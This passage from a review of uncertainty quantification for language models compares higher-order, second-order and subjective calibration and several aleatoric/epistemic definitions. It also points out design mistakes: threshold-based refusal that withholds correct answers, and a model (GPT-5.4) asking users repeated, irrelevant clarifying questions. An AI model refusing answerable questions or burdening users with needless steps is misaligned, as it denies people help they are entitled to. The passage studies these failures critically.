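Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to k answers per input and apply it to any method that outputs several possible distributions, including an ensemble. A method is higher-order calibrated if these distributions match the true ones across all the inputs that receive the same output. They prove that, for such a method, the average entropy in the Bayesian formula equals the average true entropy for those inputs, and the mutual information equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the mean prediction.

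The Bayesian and true-distribution decompositions agree on average for a higher-order calibrated ensemble. When asked to name one part of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen), an ensemble whose members are each certain of a single answer is not higher-order calibrated, because it implies that independent people would always give the same answer, when they would often give different ones.

The test needs several independent answers to the same question. Researchers can get these by asking several experts or by sampling from a larger model that they want a smaller one to imitate. But they can't get them for an event that happens only once, such as one patient's recovery. With k answers per question, the match is only approximate, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two answers are enough if the decomposition measures spread with squared error instead of entropy.

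*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure and correct the error for existing yes-or-no classifiers. The true variance is the share of pairs in which both answers are "yes", minus the square of the average probability of "yes". For the X-rays, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the first case and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the second. The method adds a little noise to the classifier's outputs, because without some such smoothing the estimate may remain inaccurate even with unlimited data.

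*Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, among inputs that receive the same predicted distribution of probabilities, the mean of that distribution matches how often the answer is "yes". Despite the similar name, this is a much weaker test than second-order calibration. Suppose an ensemble is shown only fair coins, and half its networks always give heads a probability of 1 while the other half always give it 0. The ensemble passes the weaker test because its mean prediction is 0.5 and half the coins land heads. It is not second-order calibrated, because its predicted probabilities have a variance of 0.25 while the true probabilities have a variance of zero.

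### Calibration without right and wrong answers

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests calibration without marking each answer right or wrong. The method requires a user to assign each response a loss, which is lower when the response better matches a correct one. As in the decision-based framework of Bickford Smith and colleagues, uncertainty is the lowest expected loss of any response, here calculated from the model's own probabilities. The model is calibrated if the actual average loss matches the expected loss, so prompts with an expected loss of 0.2, for example, have an actual average loss of 0.2.

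The loss now encodes the grading rule. Suppose the user asks who played the snake, and a response has a loss of 0 if it contains the name the user wanted and 1 otherwise. Naming one actor has an expected loss of 0.5, but "Holloway in 1967, Johansson in 2016" has an expected loss of 0. Allowing the longer answer removes the uncertainty, even though it is still unclear which film the user meant.

On question-answering datasets, this measure was generally better calibrated than asking the model how confident it was or whether its answer was true. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because only that measure used the scoring function.

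Wang and Holmes also define epistemic uncertainty for a prompt that contains worked examples, as the amount by which the expected loss would fall if the prompt included further examples generated by the model itself. They note that clarifying questions and their answers could replace the examples. Ambiguity would then count as epistemic to the extent that the answers reduce the loss.

### Mistakes shown in experiments

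Wang and Holmes compared total and epistemic uncertainty as ways to decide where extra information would help. Language models translated English sentences into Kurdish and Tamil using four worked examples, and the system could send some sentences to a more expensive prompt with 128. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choosing sentences by epistemic uncertainty consistently gave better translations than choosing at random, while choosing by total uncertainty did not always do so. Some of the total uncertainty came from there being several acceptable wordings, which more examples wouldn't change.

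The advantage was smaller with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose expected losses were also less accurate. Its average calibration error was 0.303, compared with 0.083 for GPT-4o. Separating the reducible uncertainty helps less when the model's predictions are unreliable.

Wang and Ni's results show a second mistake, which is treating disagreement among correct answers as a sign that they may be wrong. A system that refuses to answer whenever agreement is below 0.5 would withhold the correct answer "acetaminophen". The experiments measured the drop in confidence but not refusals, so they don't show how often a deployed system would withhold correct answers. That depends on its threshold and its users' questions.

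GPT-5.4 also asked users many repeated and irrelevant questions when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask about ambiguous requests. But a broad instruction caused this, and no uncertainty score was involved, so the result doesn't show that a wrong label leads to unnecessary questions.

### Mistakes that follow from the definitions

Combining one paper's score with another paper's advice leads to other mistakes, though the experiments described here don't test them. Liu and colleagues recommend retrieval for reducing epistemic uncertainty. Under the clarification-based labels, uncertainty about a fair coin toss is epistemic, so a system that used those labels and followed that advice would search for facts about the toss, even though no document can predict its outcome.

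The Bayesian labels can lead to the opposite mistake. If a single network splits its probability between two actors when asked about the 1967 film, all of its uncertainty is aleatoric under the Bayesian definition. A developer who takes "aleatoric" to mean "ambiguous" might have the system ask which film the user means, even though the user already specified it. The right response would be to look up the actor.

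A similar error can occur with clear questions that have several good answers. Under the clarification-based labels, a model that knows both princesses in *Frozen* can have a high epistemic uncertainty score, so a system that refuses when the score is high would refuse a question it can answer.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even when the papers all claim to use the standard definitions. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. One is the Bayesian entropy formula. The other calls the lowest achievable expected loss aleatoric and the model's additional loss epistemic, for a choice of loss functions. The table applies both to a single model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 for a fair coin.

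| Definition | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian entropy formula | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| Expected loss, logarithmic | 1 bit | 0.737 bits |
| Expected loss, 1 for a wrong guess | 0.5 | 0 |

The epistemic score is zero in the first row because there is no second model to disagree with, and zero in the last row because guessing heads is as good as any other guess for a fair coin. Only the logarithmic loss shows that the model's probability is wrong.

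AUROCs for "epistemic" scores are also hard to compare, because papers test the scores against different targets. Ling and colleagues tested whether their score identified wrong labels, while Tomov and colleagues tested whether theirs tracked divergence from an estimated true distribution. To find out which of two scores works better, a researcher needs to run both on the same questions and models, with the same grading rule and target.
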